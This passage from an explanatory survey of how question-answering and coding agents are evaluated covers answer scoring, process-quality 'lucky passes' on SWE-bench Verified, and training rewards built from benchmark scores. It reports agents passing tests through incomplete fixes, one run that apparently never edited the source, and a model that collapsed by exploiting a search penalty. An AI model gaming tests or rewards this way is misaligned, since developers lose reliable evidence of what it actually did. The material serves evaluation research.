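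In the main test, 15 models answered the complex questions from memory, so there were no searches to score. GPT-4.1 compared their final answers with the references. OpenAI's o3 did best in these 2025 results, with an F1 of 61.2 and 38.7% of the questions completely right. According to a footnote in the paper, a question may have several valid decompositions, some more detailed than others.

MoNaCo gives partial credit for numbers. If the reference answer is *a* and the model's is *b*, the score is 1 − |*a* − *b*| / max(|*a*|, |*b*|). A model that counts 40 items when there are 50 gets 0.8, whereas FanOutQA would give it 0. But a model that guesses 50% when the answer is 40% also gets 0.8, so a fairly high score on such a question is weak evidence that the model found the facts.

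Wolfson and colleagues did test some of the intermediate questions separately, posing all 8,549 list questions to GPT-4o and Llama 3-70B. GPT-4o found 61.1% of the items on lists of two to five, 53.5% on lists of 21 to 100, and 27.6% on lists of 101 to 500. Its precision was higher on the long lists than on the short ones, so it was mostly leaving items out. This weakness probably lowers the final scores, but the results don't show which final answers were wrong because of an incomplete list.

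### Locating failures by changing the setting

Wolfson and colleagues also varied what the models received, much as FanOutQA does with its three settings. These are the F1 scores for final answers.

| Setting | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| No documents, but 21 worked examples showing every step | 55.1 | 51.4 |
| Top 20 search results | 37.3 | 35.1 |
| All the reference evidence | 58.7 | 58.8 |

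When all the evidence is in the prompt, a failed search can't explain a wrong answer. Both models still lost about 41 points in this setting, which must come mostly from errors in reading and combining the facts, along with any marking errors. Replacing the search results with the full evidence raised the two models' scores by 21 and 24 points. Scoring only the final answers was therefore enough to show that search and combining the facts both caused large losses.

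The worked examples raised GPT-4o's score by six points, even though they contained no facts about the new questions. Examples with only short explanations didn't help. Part of GPT-4o's difficulty was therefore in working through the questions rather than knowing the facts.

Basic search lowered the scores by 11.7 and 12.6 points compared with giving the models no documents, even though the prompt told them to ignore irrelevant results. This isn't a fair test of an agent's searching, because the system searched only once per question, by matching words, and returned 20 paragraphs, tables or lists, while the average question needs evidence from 43 pages. An agent that searches repeatedly might do much better, but the paper didn't test one.

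The setting with full evidence can put dozens of documents into one prompt, and a system that read them one at a time might combine them better. About half of the answers can change over the years, so some of the benefit of the evidence may come from replacing outdated facts.

*DetourBench* (November 2026) changes much less at once. In one experiment, agents had to find the right provisions in a set of linked records. In half of the runs, the starting page included a sentence naming a useful "point-in-time view" of the records. The other half omitted that sentence but kept the link to the view. Four models tried 40 problems three times in each condition, for 960 runs.

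Without the sentence, average success fell by 41 percentage points and use of the view fell by 63. Claude Opus 4.8 opened the view in 77% of runs with the sentence and 2% without it, and its success rate fell from 85% to 42%. Success rates alone show that the sentence mattered, and the log shows that this was probably because agents overlooked an available route.

The repeated runs give some evidence of whether a model can repeat a success. Without the sentence, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Opus 4.8 had similar success rates, 38% and 42%, but DeepSeek solved only 8% of the problems on all three tries, while Opus solved 40%. If DeepSeek had an independent 38% chance on every try, it would solve 5.5% of the problems all three times, so most of its successes were close to luck. An evaluator can detect this kind of luck from final results alone, although repeated runs would not expose a shortcut that works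 every time.

*DetourBench* also measures efficiency without a human's reference route. Its tasks are small enough for a program to search every possible sequence of actions and find the shortest successful one, though the open web is far too large for this method. On 25 longer tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded least often of five models (58.7%), but its successful runs were closer to the shortest route than those of DeepSeek or Qwen. For failed runs, the program calculates how many more actions the agent needed. In 95 of 99 failures, the agent used up its allowed actions, and in half of those it was within three actions of the goal.

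Changing the setting shows where a system loses points on average. To learn whether search or combining went wrong on a particular question, an evaluator still needs something like *AgentHop*'s record of which papers the agent read.

### Lucky passes in software tasks

The software benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a reported problem to fix in a real code repository and scores only whether the changed code passes a set of tests. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 of the benchmark's tasks. They classified 122 of these runs (10.7%) as "lucky passes", meaning that the code passed after a weak process.

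Their method has four steps.

1. Fixed rules label each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. Searching the code counts as exploration, for example, and running tests counts as verification.
2. A program merges five other passing runs on the same task into a graph. Equivalent actions share a point in the graph, and different routes become branches.
3. The program scores the run from 0 to 100. Half the score depends on how much of the closest route the run covered and how steadily it moved from exploration to implementation to verification. Another 40% compares its actions and stages with the reference in other ways, and every passing run gets the last 10 points.
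4. A passing run is "lucky" below 47, "solid" from 47 up to 70, and "ideal" from 70.

The cutoff of 47 comes from a pilot study, where it best separated passing runs from failing ones under a different formula. The 10.7% therefore depends partly on a cutoff that the researchers could have set differently. When they rebuilt the graphs using only runs by models other than the one being scored, the figure was 8.3%.

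The label also covers several faults. In 42 runs, the agent repeated similar attempts until something worked. In 19, it made a quick change and never tested it, and in five it kept exploring far too long. In another 41, it made incomplete fixes that passed because the tests were inadequate. In one of these, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug and apparently never edited the source file. Either the tests didn't check the fix or the log missed an edit. Better tests would help more with such cases than scoring the process would.

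The remaining 15 runs were valid but different from the reference, and leaving them out lowers the lucky share to 9.4%. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it and checked the fix, but scored 37 because it covered only 11.3% of the reference. Merging five successful runs reduces but doesn't remove the problem of a single reference.

Sahoo and colleagues found that all eight models changed position when ranked by the average quality of their passing runs instead of by pass rate. The last column here combines their figures to show the share of all runs that passed without being lucky.

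| Model | Pass rate | Average quality of passing runs | Lucky share of passing runs | Passed and not lucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 0.5% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 1.0% | 85.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 18.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 56.1 | 19.4% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 23.2% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 58.3 | 15.3% | 38.8% |
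| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 59.2 | 7.6% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 63.4 | 4.1% | 33.5% |

GPT-4o ranks last on pass rate but third on quality. The quality average covers only passing runs, but that doesn't explain the rise, because GPT-4o's failed runs also scored higher than those of most other models. With failed runs included, it still ranks third, or fourth if passing runs keep their extra 10 points. Counting lucky passes as failures leaves the pass-rate order unchanged, except that GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini swap places, with less than a point between them. It also changes the size of some gaps. For example, Opus 4.6 trails Opus 4.5 by about 11 points on pass rate, but by about 25 when lucky passes count as failures.

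The 10.7% isn't an estimate of how often question-answering systems reach correct answers through bad steps. An agent that tries changes until the tests pass is inefficient, but the tests still give some support for its result. An agent answering a question usually has no such test. If it finds the answer on one reliable page, it may not need a separate verification stage, so a score that expects one would penalize it unfairly.

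The method of building references also transfers imperfectly. It needs at least five passing runs per task, which ruled out 13 of the original 60 tasks, and on a hard question-answering benchmark it would rule out the questions that systems seldom get right. Any passing run can be included in the reference, even if its process was bad. On the question about the first and third presidents, the run that mistook Madison for the third president answered "yes" and would qualify. The reference might also omit decomposition B. If a fifth of correct runs used it, a random selection of five would exclude it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

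### When the score becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned high rewards more likely. An outcome reward depends on the final answer, while a process reward scores individual steps or the plan. A benchmark's scoring method can easily become a reward, which changes what the score means afterwards.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, compared the two kinds. Their method, ReasonRAG, scores a step without a reference decomposition. From the point that the step has reached, a model completes the run *k* times. If completion *i* has a final-answer F1 of *vᵢ* and the whole run takes *nᵢ* steps, then:

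- Step reward = (1/*k*) × the sum of *vᵢ* × α^*nᵢ* over all *k* completions

Because α is at most 1, longer runs earn less. If α = 0.9 and every completion answers the presidents question correctly, a first step towards decomposition A earns 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and one towards the two-step decomposition B earns 0.9² = 0.81. Both strategies earn a reward, with more for the shorter one. But the step that wrongly names Madison as the third president also earns 0.59 if every completion goes on to answer "yes", because each step's reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on whether the step is.

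The researchers had GPT-4o explore possible steps for questions from three datasets, which produced 13,289 pairs, each with a better and a worse next step. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the better steps and tested it on five benchmarks.

| Training | Questions used | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.8 |
| Imitating the better steps | About 5,000 | 32.0 |
| Outcome rewards | About 5,000 | 28.9 |
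| Outcome rewards | About 10,000 | 39.9 |
| Process rewards | About 5,000 | 42.3 |

Process rewards did best and needed fewer questions. An outcome reward gives a whole run one number, so one bad conclusion after four good searches counts against all five steps. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the process-trained model learned from steps written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, and the question count leaves out the many runs GPT-4o made on each question. Access to GPT-4o's steps can't be the whole explanation, because imitating them directly didn't help. These scores measure only final answers, so they show that process rewards produced more correct answers but not that the steps became sounder.

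In *APEX-Searcher*, Chen and colleagues train a planner separately from the model that carries out the searches, and they reward the planner for matching human-written reference decompositions. A program pairs each generated sub-question with at most one human sub-question and accepts the pair if their similarity is above 0.8. The reward is twice the number of accepted pairs divided by the total number of sub-questions in both plans. For example, one question asks for the maternal grandfather of the ancient king Antiochus X Eusebes. A natural reference plan asks for his mother and then for her father. If the planner writes three sub-questions and only one matches, it earns 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4.

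The paper acknowledges that a complex question has no single correct plan, and describes the reward as robust to reordering and rewording. But the reward, like any comparison with one stored plan, penalizes a valid plan that follows a different strategy.

Chen and colleagues report that training raised the planner's reward on test questions and also improved final answers. With the search model's training held fixed, training the planner raised average exact match on four benchmarks from 33.6% to 37.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 24.2% to 33.5% for one with 3 billion. The human plans all came from MuSiQue, but scores also rose on the other three benchmarks.

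*PiCA* rewards progress towards the answer. A separate reward model estimates *f*(*t*), the probability that the run will end in a correct answer given everything up to step *t*. The reward for a step is log *f*(*t*) − log *f*(*t* − 1). A search that raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 gets a reward of log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, and one that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.3 gets −0.69. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the log of the last estimate minus the log of the first, so an agent gains nothing from a detour that raises the estimate and then lowers it back to where it was.

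The reward model was trained on about 60,000 runs in which DeepSeek-V3 had marked each step against MuSiQue's reference sub-questions and sub-answers. DeepSeek-V3 was told to mark a search as a failure if it departed significantly from the reference's logic, so it could mark a valid alternative strategy as a failure. The effect is limited because the training formula explicitly raises the reward only for steps marked as successes. The reward model learns the value of all other steps from whether the run ended in a correct answer.

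With these rewards, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 39.6% exact match over seven benchmarks, about 15% higher in relative terms than with outcome rewards alone. When the researchers instead used a cruder step score, adding only a penalty for each search to the outcome reward, the model learned faster at first, but then its responses kept getting shorter and its accuracy collapsed after about 100 training steps. The number of searches can be a reasonable measure of efficiency, but not when a model has an incentive to lower it.

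The three methods draw on different parts of a benchmark, and so they affect different scores.

| Method | What training takes from the benchmark | Score that loses its original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonRAG | Final answers | The reward itself, as an independent measure of whether a step is helpful |
| *APEX-Searcher* | Human sub-questions | Similarity to the reference plan |
| *PiCA* | Human sub-questions, sub-answers and final answers | Agreement with the reference steps |

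If a model has never trained on human decompositions, a high similarity between its decompositions and human ones is some evidence that it worked out a sensible plan by itself. After training with *APEX-Searcher*'s reward, high similarity mainly shows that the training succeeded. Testing on unseen questions doesn't fully solve this, because the model has also learned the annotators' habits, such as how finely they split a question and which fact they look up first. Comparing its similarity score with that of a model without this training would therefore be unfair to the second model.

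Final-answer accuracy is less vulnerable to training on the scored output. A model that trained on final answers and then answers new questions correctly has done what the benchmark claims to measure, even if its steps are poor, but resemblance to a human plan is usually only a stand-in for good planning. An evaluator can test a trained planner by giving its plans and an untrained model's plans to the same search system and comparing the final answers, or by checking whether each plan would settle the question. Withholding the test decompositions, as FanOutQA does, also helps, though developers can still learn how the human plans are written from the published ones.
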